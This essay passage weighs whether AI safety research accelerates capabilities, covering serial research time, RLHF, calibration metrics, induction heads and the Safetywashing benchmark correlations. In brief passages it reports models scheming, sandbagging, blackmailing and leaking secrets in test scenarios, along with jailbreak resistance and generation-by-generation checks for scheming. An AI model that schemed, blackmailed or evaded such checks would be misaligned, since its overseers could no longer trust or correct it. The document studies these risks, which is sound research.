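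Soares expected AGI to arrive before the 25-year chains in his example could finish, but he plans for the cases in which humanity succeeds, and he expects more time in those cases. Planning this way is reasonable if the length of the chains is also uncertain, because a lost year then matters whenever the chains would otherwise have finished just in time.

### Slower growth as good news

Yudkowsky (2013) applied the same idea to the whole economy nine years before Soares, in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*. He expected the future to depend on a race between friendly and unfriendly AI. He thought friendly AI would need a theory of stable self-improvement, which would let an AI rewrite itself without losing its goals. If friendly AI lost, he thought the most likely reason would be the serial depth of the research needed for this theory, meaning how many steps had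 to be done one after another.

Yudkowsky thought AGI work is easier to divide among people than Friendly AI work. The builders of an unfriendly AI can combine many separately developed pieces without understanding why the result works. Friendly AI needs more mathematics and insight, and its parts have to fit one theory. Unfriendly AI probably also gains more from raw computing power. Economic growth supplies more researchers and computers, so it should help unfriendly AI more. He would have preferred a world in which unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to one in which it was due in 2035.

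He asked whether a good person should take or avoid chances to speed up the economy. He did not recommend trying to slow it, which he thought would have little effect and could be risky. He accepted that growth would pay for more friendly-AI research, but argued that it would also pay for every other kind of AI research, and that most AI research contributed to unfriendly AI.

In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky put the odds that friendly AI contains such insight-heavy problems at between 2:1 and 4:1. He called this the main weak point of his argument, though he thought the opposite claim was weaker still. One reader gave a good reason to doubt the asymmetry. Chip research already had so much funding that it had probably used up the gains from adding people, while friendly-AI research had hardly any funding. On this view, hardware progress was closer to its serial limit than safety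 research was. Another reader pointed out that institutions such as peer review let many people share work that looks serial, and that this has helped mathematicians explore new areas quickly.

Katja Grace argued in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* that growth should have the opposite effect. If productivity rises and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done in parallel, without a newcomer having to learn the subject from scratch. Driverless cars, for example, would give researchers more time to think.

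Grace is right about growth that gives each researcher more working hours or better tools. She recognises that the argument would change if growth sped up many activities but left people's ability to think and prepare unchanged. That exception matters here because a larger AI budget may just add another laboratory, without giving anyone more time to think, as an hour saved in traffic does. Comparing the two effects requires knowing how the extra money is spent, which the growth rate alone doesn't show.

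### Speeding up everything in proportion

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also disagreed with Yudkowsky in 2013. He thought the effect on parallel work was tiny compared with the other effects of growth. Ageing and natural disasters do not speed up with the economy, he argued, and wars and accidents speed up less than the economy does, so faster growth means fewer wars and accidents before any given technological milestone. Better education might also make somebody more likely to delay running a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky answered that growth would bring that decision closer and leave less time for the serial thought needed to decide well.

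In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Wiblin asked Christiano about a 20% speed-up of all AI research, including both safety and capabilities. Christiano said that this "doesn't matter that much from an alignment perspective", because it mostly makes everything happen sooner. Other effects could matter, such as how much computing hardware exists or what political changes occur before powerful AI arrives, but he expected the net effect to be small and hard to determine. He thought the main benefit of faster AI was to people and animals alive over the next hundred years.

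With Soares's numbers, if safety research and AGI development both go 20% faster, the chains of safety research finish in 20.8 years instead of 25, and AGI arrives in 21.7 years instead of 26. The safety research still finishes first. But if the chains consist of thinking that nobody can speed up, they still take 25 years, and AGI arrives more than three years before they are finished. Christiano and Soares can therefore agree about the arithmetic and disagree about whether anyone can speed up all the safety research by 20%.

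A capability side effect is also different from a proportional speed-up. Christiano distinguishes work that mainly changes when things become possible from work that changes the direction of development. By his definition, the average piece of AI work contributes nothing to the direction, because it brings the good and the bad forward together. He thinks people who care about the long term should be selective about which problems they work on. A safety researcher whose side effect is small and whose safety contribution is well above average can therefore take some comfort from his view, but it doesn't justify projects that mainly advance capability.

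He would accept less time to think about alignment if twice as many people worked on AI and half of them cared about the long term. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, reproduced the conversation in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (2019) and disagreed. Bensinger would consider faster AI progress across the board bad news.

Christiano had been less sure of this in 2015. According to notes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he thought that faster AI progress might leave society less prepared for advanced AI, but that AI might also help with other threats to human survival. He was highly uncertain about the overall effect.

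### Engineering, and work that has to wait

Soares's examples of serial progress come from mathematics and theoretical physics, and one reader objected that this makes alignment look more serial than it may be. Engineering work is much easier to divide among people, as rapid technological progress in wartime suggests. Much of the difference comes from feedback. A hundred teams can each test a different way of supervising a model and adopt whichever works best, while a theorist who can't test anything has to get each step right before taking the next.

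Another reader replied that alignment wasn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew what a solution would involve even in principle. Once somebody had invented the framework, the reader argued, huge numbers of engineers could help fill it in. This disagreement is hard to settle by looking at present models, because testing works when failures are visible and people survive them, and Soares and Yudkowsky mostly fear an AI whose failure would be neither visible nor survivable. A hundred teams could all adopt a method that works only until such an AI is powerful enough to defeat it.

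Some alignment work can't begin until sufficiently capable models exist, which weakens the case for protecting the early years. A reader gave an example from interpretability. People generally can't interpret the filters in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, but they can interpret most of those in a larger network trained on varied photographs. Part of the research therefore couldn't start until the larger network existed, and language models may have similar thresholds.

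Suppose that a model good enough to study appears in year 10, the research that depends on it takes 18 years, and AGI appears in year 26. The researchers finish two years late. Bringing both dates forward by two years doesn't change that, but bringing only the first date forward by three years lets them finish a year early. A capability side effect can therefore help if it produces the needed model sooner without bringing AGI forward by as much.

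Christiano mentioned one way that faster AI progress now could mean slower progress later, when there are better models to study. If people invest heavily now and fully use the available computing power, later progress has to come from new hardware, which arrives fairly steadily. If they hold back until AI can obviously replace a lot of human labour, a rush of investment may then produce a sudden burst of progress.

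One of Soares's readers guessed that each doubling of the time between understanding the basic shape of AGI and reaching strong superintelligence might be worth 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future. The reader thought that keeping existing systems close to what was technically possible might lengthen that period. Someone else asked why such work wouldn't bring the end of the period forward as much as its beginning. That is the right question to ask about any project defended this way, and papers that improve today's models seldom answer it.

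### Whether automated research shortens serial time

Counting serial time in calendar years makes sense while humans do the research, because people can't speed up their thinking tenfold. Automated AI researchers might think that much faster than humans. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that many copies could work in parallel around the clock, and much faster than humans. Extra copies help only with work that can be divided, but faster thinking also shortens chains of steps that must be done in order. At ten times human speed, a 25-year chain would take two and a half years if every step were thinking. Steps that involve waiting for a long experiment, or for people to understand and accept a result, would shrink less.

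AI systems that speed up safety research can also speed up capability research. In an invented example, safety research needs 25 years and AGI research needs 24, both at today's speed. After 14 years, automated researchers become available and double the speed of both. The remaining 11 years of safety work then take 5.5 years and the remaining 10 years of AGI work take 5, so AGI still comes first, after 19 years, half a year before safety research finishes.

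The dangerous interval shrinks from a year to six months but contains the same amount of research. The change helps only if the length of the interval matters, and not just the order.

| Speed of AGI research from year 14 | Speed of safety research from year 14 | AGI complete | Safety complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 24 | 25 |
| 2× | 1× | 19 | 25 |
| 2× | 1.5× | 19 | 21.3 |
| 2× | 2× | 19 | 19.5 |
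| 2× | 2.2× | 19 | 19 |
| 2× | 3× | 19 | 17.7 |

Safety research has 11 years of work left and AGI research has 10, so safety research must speed up more than 1.1 times as much as AGI research to finish first. If automation arrived in year 20, with 5 and 4 years of work left, the figure would be 1.25. In year 23, with 2 years and 1 year left, it would be 2. The later automation arrives, the larger the advantage safety research needs, even though it is only one year behind in each case.

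*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capability research because safety is harder to measure. So far, the successes in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) concern only alignment tasks that researchers can measure. The search for new concepts, which Soares considers the most serial work, offers automated researchers no obvious score to improve. But capability research needs large experiments, so a shortage of computing power could hold it back. Work that needs mostly thought would then gain more from fast automated researchers. It is uncertain whether this outweighs the measurement problem.

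People also have to trust the automated researchers before they can rely on the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps humans align the next. Before each step, the humans estimate the probability that the new agent isn't scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). The plan requires that the first agent isn't scheming and that each new agent is only a little more capable than the last. The checks have to happen in sequence, because people can't properly use one generation to help assess the next until it has passed its own check. Faster capability research leaves less time for this sequence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if capability advances twice as fast, people have only half as long to use systems at any given level for safety research.

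How much a delay helps also depends on whether time or computing power limits safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. By the end of that period, research runs ten times as fast as at the start with the same computing power. A company can take extra computing power for safety from its customers, which doesn't slow AI development, or from capability research, which does slow it and so also gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate.

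In Gan's main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if the company changes nothing. Taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, lowers it to 51%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. Allowing cuts to capability research as well improves the best result Gan tested by less than one percentage point. Both the 75% and the way safety knowledge grows are assumptions of the scenario. Gan finds that slowing capability research becomes more attractive when much safety progress happens without dedicated computing power, because extra computing power then helps relatively little. Soares's chains are an extreme case of this, since they need only time. But slower research also exposes people for longer to the dangers of each intermediate model, and his toy model leaves this out.

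Such a short transition would leave little room for long chains even if automation went well. If safety research ran at ten times human speed for all 18 months, it would complete 15 years of serial thinking, so a chain with 20 years left at the start would still be unfinished. Someone who expects both a fast transition and long chains therefore has good reason to protect the years before the transition begins.

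## How safety research advances capability, and how this is measured

Safety research can make AGI arrive sooner in three ways. A method developed for safety may also improve models' general performance. Findings about how models work may help other people design better ones. A safer product may reach customers sooner and earn money for more capability research. Most measurements so far cover only model performance, so they probably miss much of the total effect.

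### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to solve a safety problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a formula for the reward and the system learns to maximise it. Nobody knows how to write such a formula for most of what people want, and a system that maximises a bad one may do something nobody intended. In 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, proposed learning the reward from people's judgements instead. The researchers showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was closer to the behaviour they wanted. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could do a backflip. The researchers hoped this method would let people direct a system towards goals they could recognise but not define.

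For a language model, developers start with a base model, which has learned to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. They usually first train it to imitate answers that people have written. The model then writes several answers to each of many requests, and people choose the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts those choices:

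P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts an even split. If A leads by one point, it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, and if A leads by two points, 88%. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers raise the value of

r(answer) − β · log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability the adjusted model gives its answer, and p_old is the probability the model gave that answer before this stage. The second term penalises the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce strange answers that score highly with the reward model but no person would like.

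This procedure trains safety and ability together. People prefer answers that are polite and harmless, but they also prefer correct answers and code that runs, and the reward model learns all of these preferences. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote in 2022 that training on preferences over tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code can amount to making models more intelligent in general, because users prefer smarter models. They suggested that researchers instead model more lasting human values, such as knowledge and friendship.

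OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to its language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. In a 2022 paper, Long Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Anthropic trained an assistant with RLHF the same year, and OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, released that November. RLHF and closely related methods are now a normal part of making a commercial chat model, though how much this changed the pace of AI is disputed.

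The word "alignment" changed meaning over time. Ouyang and colleagues called language models misaligned with their users because the models' outputs could be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, call this sense of alignment "task reliability". They define an AI as aligned in this sense if it does what people want it to do, so any answer less competent than the best possible one is to some degree misaligned. Every gain in competence at a task people want done then counts as a gain in alignment, even if it doesn't make the model less likely to pursue harmful goals of its own.

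"Capability" can mean either what a model is able to do or what people can get done with it. RLHF mostly improved the second. The base model already had most of the knowledge, and the training made that knowledge much easier to use. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made the model slightly worse at some standard academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation, and they reduced these losses by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training. Measuring capability only by those tests would therefore suggest that RLHF had no capability side effect, even though it made the model far more useful.

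### Truthfulness

Research that makes a model state fewer falsehoods can advance capability as well as safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Accuracy is how often the model is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, for example. An honest model tells people what it believes. Raising accuracy is ordinary capability research, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

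The choice of metric can undo this distinction. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compare two common measures of calibration. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For answers given with confidence c, write q for the share that are right. The score is then the average of

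(q − c)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the calibration error. The second shrinks as an already accurate model becomes more accurate, whether or not it is well calibrated.

Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. Another model is right 95% of the time but always reports 80% confidence. Its calibration is worse, but it gets a better (lower) Brier score of 0.07. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that ranking by Brier score gave almost the same order as ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of 95.5%. For the root-mean-square calibration error, which measures only calibration, the correlation was only 20.1%. The Brier score is still a reasonable way to compare calibration methods on a single model, because they hardly change the model's accuracy.

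They found a similar problem with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Scores on the multiple-choice version had an 81.2% correlation with general capability. When chat models wrote their own answers, the correlation was 32.8% if answers were scored only for truth, and 72.9% if they also had to be informative. A model can avoid every falsehood by declining to comment, so most of the link with capability seems to come from requiring informative answers.

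Even a real reduction in falsehoods may increase other risks. Jha and colleagues point out that people who worry about misinformation want models to hallucinate less (invent fewer facts), but people who worry about an AI takeover may object because the same change makes the model more competent. A model with a better grasp of its own situation might also be better at scheming, or at deliberately doing badly on a test. Jha and colleagues propose studying this trade-off in experiments but don't measure it themselves. They also mention that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than its earlier GPT-4.5, a case in which truthfulness didn't improve with ability.

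### Insights that help people design better systems

Interpretability research usually leaves the model it studies unchanged, but an explanation of how a model works can show designers what a new one needs. In a fairly clear case from 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, small mechanisms inside language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter", an induction head helps the model predict "Potter" the next time it reads "Harry". Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

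Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues published *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, which presented H3, a design for language models. Most language models use attention, which compares each word with the words before it and takes a lot of computation. They wanted an alternative that takes less. They cited the work on induction heads and used a small artificial task based on it to find out what earlier alternatives could not do, then built H3 to do it. A model that combined H3 with two attention layers predicted text a little better than an ordinary model of the same size.

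The citation shows that the interpretability work influenced H3's design, but not by how much. Fu, Dao and colleagues also used an older memory task that tests for much the same weakness, so they might well have arrived at H3 anyway. In that case, the capability side effect is small or zero.

Research on scalable oversight can also advance capabilities. One way to supervise a model whose work is hard to check is to judge each step of its reasoning instead of only the final result. Ren and colleagues report that researchers increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for this step-by-step feedback and for improving performance in mathematics. Judging each step shows the model where it went wrong, so it is useful to anyone who wants a better problem solver, even if they don't care about supervision.

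### Safer products and earlier deployment

A company may hold back an AI system because it is too unreliable for customers to buy, or because the company's managers fear a disaster that would harm them too. Safety research can remove both obstacles. For example, few businesses will use a coding agent that deletes a customer's files in one job out of a hundred. If researchers fix the fault, the company can sell the agent and spend the revenue on its next model. The agent may be no better at writing code than before, so a test of its programming skill wouldn't detect this side effect.

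The argument is more worrying when the system could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a company will release a system if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. The company accepts far more risk than the public would, because most of the harm would fall on other people. The chance is 20%, so the company waits. Safety researchers then reduce it to 4%, and the company releases the system. The research has made the system five times safer, but it has also raised the risk people face from zero to 4%.

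If the company would have released the system anyway, the same research cuts the risk from 20% to 4%. So the effect of the research depends on whether the company would otherwise have held the system back, and for how long. A delay also protects people only until someone else releases an equally dangerous system. Anyone who expects competitors to do so soon has little reason to regret the research.

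The value of safety research also depends on whether small failures give warning of large ones. If an AI with fewer faults does less harm, nearly all safety research helps. But some faults may stay hidden until systems become much more capable. Work on today's visible faults would then give companies profitable, well-behaved products, which they would see as a good reason to trust the next one.

One argument for being more wary of work on current products than of abstract theory is that companies already have a commercial reason to fix their products. An outside researcher who helps them may mostly bring forward work they would have done themselves. Companies have much less reason to fund theory that applies only to far more powerful systems, so such theory probably adds more to the total amount of research. But it could also do more damage, because it might remove the last obstacle to selling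 a system that is still unsafe, when no company would otherwise have removed it.

Safety research can also slow companies down, by finding faults and adding tests that models must pass. Without regulation, cautious companies will adopt more of these tests than reckless ones, which could give the reckless ones the lead. That risk depends on how long the tests take and whether customers will pay for the extra reliability. Cheap training methods that improve a product are more likely to speed deployment, while expensive tests are more likely to delay it.

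### Reporting safety and capability together

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed in 2022 that researchers measure the side effects of their own methods. In their example, one new version of a model scores higher on a safety metric and has the same general capabilities as before, while another improves on both. They think only the first clearly improves safety, since greater capability can make a model riskier as well as safer.

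They ask for two measurements. The researcher should test how much the method improves the safety metric, and then how much it changes some common indicator of general capability, such as the score in Atari games or the accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test. The safety gain should be larger than the one that would have come with better models anyway. One way to write this is

extra safety = ΔS − b · ΔC

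where ΔS and ΔC are the changes in the safety and capability scores, and b is the amount by which the safety score normally rises for each point of capability. With b = 0.5, a method that adds 4 points of capability and 2 points of safety provides no extra safety. A method that adds the same 2 points of safety and leaves capability alone provides 2. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that more cautious researchers look for methods of this latter kind, which have almost no effect on capability.

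Hendrycks and Mazeika's worked example is anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. An image classifier that has never seen a picture of some animal should flag it as unfamiliar rather than confidently call it a dog. The usual measure is the probability that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Among ordinary ImageNet classifiers, the more accurate ones are also better at detecting anomalies. Someone who trains a more accurate classifier can therefore also report better anomaly detection, though the classifier is no safer than one would expect from its accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that other methods can improve detection without substantially raising accuracy.

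One of the three objections Hendrycks and Mazeika answer comes from researchers who say they have to advance capabilities to study certain long-term safety problems. They reply that there are already plenty of important, neglected problems to study, and that many other people are advancing capabilities, so safety researchers can wait and use the results. This is a good answer for most projects, though researchers might wait a long time to study a safety problem that depends on an unusual capability.

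Others say that a well-meaning team has to build powerful AI before its competitors do. Hendrycks and Mazeika find it very doubtful that any team could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even if one could, they say, putting the resources into safety research might reduce the risk more.

The last objection is that safety work will create a false sense of security and lead companies to deploy models earlier. They answered that many companies clearly had no credible safety effort in 2022, and some had no safety research team, but that the field should guard against the problem in future. The largest developers now have safety teams and publish safety results with their models, so the objection is stronger than it was then.

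Reporting both a safety metric and a capability metric takes little effort, and it would expose many projects that improve safety only by making the model more capable overall. But these metrics cover only the model being tested. The paper on induction heads would show no change on either one, and neither counts the revenue from a more reliable product. The result also depends on which capability test the researcher picks. RLHF appears to add almost no capability when measured by reading comprehension, but a substantial amount when measured by how useful customers find the model.

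### The Safetywashing study

Ren and colleagues ran the first large test of how far safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, can be separated from capability. They define "safetywashing" as presenting a capability gain as progress on safety. Hendrycks contributed the idea for the study and made the main decisions about its presentation, so the study is not an independent check on his earlier proposal.

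They took 26 chat models and collected each one's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering such things as general knowledge, common sense and mathematics. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores along which the models differed most. That sum, called the first principal component, is a model's capability score:

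capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is a rescaled benchmark score and each w is its weight. This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. The scores ran from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Next they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score always meant safer, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. If no models tie, this is

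ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. A value of 100% means that both rankings are the same, 0% means that they are unrelated, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. They also calculated correlations with the computing power used to train the models, which they could estimate for 21 of them.

For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American school tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

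| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Human preference | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Avoiding misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |
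| Bias in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Bias in ambiguous questions | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Ethical conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP Biosecurity | −87.5% | −91.1% |

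In Chatbot Arena, users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers in 80 conversations by criteria designed to match human preferences. Developers use both to show how well RLHF and similar training have worked, and both rank models in roughly the order of their capability. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely measure capability.

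Benchmarks on the same topic could give opposite results. More capable models knew more about ethics but were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. They did better on older tests of robustness, such as questions with typing errors and rewritten sentences, but not on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. For following instructions, the correlation with capability was 57.8% when the instructions were simple and checkable, such as a word limit, but only 16.1% when somebody was trying to trick the model into breaking a rule. Ren and colleagues argue from this that researchers should measure each benchmark's correlation with capability instead of relying on verbal arguments about which topics count as safety. Their argument is convincing for benchmarks, but they also call alignment theory a counterproductive guide for machine-learning research,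 which correlations between test scores can't establish.

Some of the figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The weapons benchmark rates a model as less safe the more relevant facts it knows, so its strong negative correlation is unsurprising. GPQA's creators intended its difficult science questions for experiments in which people use an AI to find answers they couldn't check alone, but a model's own GPQA score doesn't come from such an experiment. The 77.7% figure shows that the questions test knowledge and reasoning, but it doesn't show that every oversight method is capability research.

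The sample is also small. The 26 models come from only eight families, and eight of the models are versions of Qwen 1.5. Even if all 26 were independent, the 95% range for MT-Bench's correlation would be roughly 57% to 90%. For Discrim-Eval, it would run from slightly below zero to above 60%, so its "low" label is uncertain.

Ren and colleagues recommend that creators of safety benchmarks report how closely scores correlate with capability, and they don't expect warnings about proper use to be enough. BBQ, a test of social bias, uses ambiguous questions to reveal bias and includes questions with clear answers for comparison. Scores on the clear questions have a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet developers such as Google DeepMind have reported them as a safety measure. Companies want to look responsible and researchers want grants, so both have reason to choose whichever safety metric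 is easiest to improve.

### Results from newer models

Later studies of newer models found a similar mixture, though none of those below repeats the same measurements. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models from 31 families on 39 safety benchmarks and 17 capability benchmarks, which they sorted by the concept each is supposed to measure. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked the models quite differently, while capability benchmarks for different concepts, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as those for the same one. They also confirmed the problem with BBQ, whose accuracy score agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. That score is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

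*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on tests of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. In one test, R-Judge, models read records of what agents did and decide which were unsafe. The official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that models catch with how often their warnings are right. F1 had a 76% correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the share of safe records that models correctly called safe had a correlation of only 16%. Both scores come from the same answers, so whether R-Judge measures capability depends on which score is used.

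The official score also gives too much credit to a model that answers "unsafe" every time. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, such a model gets an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

More capable models also tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional test scenarios. Avoidance of such behaviour had a correlation of −44% with a combined MMLU and GPQA score. This fits the earlier results on sycophancy and conduct in text games, although the scenarios differ.

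Wang and colleagues also show that small samples can easily mislead. Across seven models, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, was −64%, which suggested a trade-off. Across 18 models it was 2%. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative. The correlations from the 26 older models are steadier, but not steady enough for a ten-point difference between them to mean much.

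*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 10% between models' safety and their ratings on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Its safety score reflects how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, in areas such as cyberattacks and copying themselves. It uses the LMArena rating as a measure of general capability, whereas Ren and colleagues had examined the same leaderboard as an alignment benchmark. Researchers can reasonably use it for both, which is good evidence that user preference and capability overlap closely.

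A benchmark can have a low correlation with capability without measuring safety in general. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused data from the Safetywashing study to compare the benchmarks whose scores capability did not explain. Most had very low correlations with one another, except for three jailbreak tests. Wang and colleagues also found 72% agreement between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, even after adjusting for knowledge. Resistance to harmful requests therefore seems fairly consistent across tests, but a model that has it may still flatter users or be badly calibrated.

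The correlations may also change as definitions of safety change. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that researchers have generally measured safety by whether a model refuses harmful questions, but that some now also want the model to answer helpfully, for example by explaining why it can't comply. A weak model can refuse as well as a strong one, but a good explanation takes some ability, so scores on the newer kind of test will probably correlate more closely with capability.

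### What a correlation across models cannot show

A high correlation means that more capable models tend to get better safety scores, but it doesn't show that safety research made them more capable. The models in the Safetywashing study differ greatly in size and training compute, and a larger model trained on more text usually does better on both safety and capability tests. MT-Bench scores had a 64.2% correlation with capability even among base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a base model into a chat model. So most of the relationship can exist without RLHF, and the 78.7% correlation for chat models is not evidence that RLHF raised capability.

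A low correlation between safety and capability scores also doesn't show that a safety method has no effect on capability. If every company adopted a method that raised its models' capability scores by the same amount and left their resistance to jailbreaks unchanged, all the models would be more capable, but they would keep their order on both measures, so the correlation would stay the same.

Anomaly detection is the opposite case. It normally improves with accuracy, so a benchmark for it would have a high correlation, but researchers have found ways to improve it separately from accuracy. A safety researcher can therefore work on a benchmark that correlates with capability without advancing capability. The correlation is more useful for deciding what to work on. If a benchmark measures something important and correlates closely with capability, larger models will probably do better on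 it without help from safety researchers, so Ren and colleagues advise those researchers to choose problems that will persist or get worse.

To find out whether a particular method raises capability, researchers have to change only that method. They could train two copies of one base model with equal data and computing power, use the safety method on only one, and test both for safety and capability. Ren and colleagues come closest to this by comparing base models with chat models, and they find that calibration error is 11.5% higher on average in the chat models. But chat models go through several kinds of training, so the comparison doesn't show which kind raised the error.

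Even a perfect experiment of this sort would measure only the method's effect on one model. It would not show whether H3's designers would have found the same weakness without the work on induction heads, or whether a company would have kept an unreliable agent off the market for another year.

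## How large the side effects are

A safety method may greatly improve a model without making AGI arrive much sooner, if another team was about to publish the same improvement. A smaller improvement that nobody else was looking for could bring AGI forward more.

### Counterfactual effect

The capability side effect of safety research includes only progress that would not have happened without the research. Suppose a safety team publishes a training method in January that improves models as much as the whole field normally does in 20 days, and another team would otherwise have published the same method in July. Until July, the field is 20 days ahead of where it would have been. After that, most of the lead disappears, because the field would have had the method by then anyway. The remaining lead comes from what people built with the method in the meantime and what the other team did instead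 of rediscovering it. If AGI is years away, the method might bring it forward by only a day or two.

The safety benefit should also be measured by how much sooner the result arrives, and this often favours safety work. Far more people look for capability improvements than for safety results, so others would usually take longer to find a missing safety result. Suppose a project yields one result of each kind, and that others would have found the capability result six months later and the safety result five years later. The project brings the safety result forward by ten times as long, even though it produces equal numbers of each. The advantage is smaller when the safety work fixes faults in commercial products, which companies would soon have fixed themselves.

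### Christiano's assessment of RLHF

Most of the debate about the size of these side effects has concerned RLHF. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He thought RLHF still mattered little to companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could remove many of the obvious faults. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but he also thought it would become increasingly certain that somebody else would develop it.

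He also argued that side effects should generally be small, because safety researchers are a small part of the field, they aren't trying to speed it up, and extra people add less when many already work on the same problem. The details of a particular case could overturn this, but he thought his critics mostly hadn't looked at them realistically.

In a footnote, he made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models probably put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

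Christiano wanted RLHF as a step towards more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Like RLHF, these methods have to learn from expensive human feedback, which most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought impractical. Their doubts strengthen his case for the benefit of RLHF but weaken his case about its side effects, because researchers who think a method impractical are unlikely to develop it soon.

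In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one reader argued that the work was either neutral, if others would have developed RLHF anyway, or harmful, if they wouldn't have. The reply was that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that most science and engineering has its effect mainly in this way. Judging whether a project is harmful on balance also requires comparing its capability side effects with its benefits.

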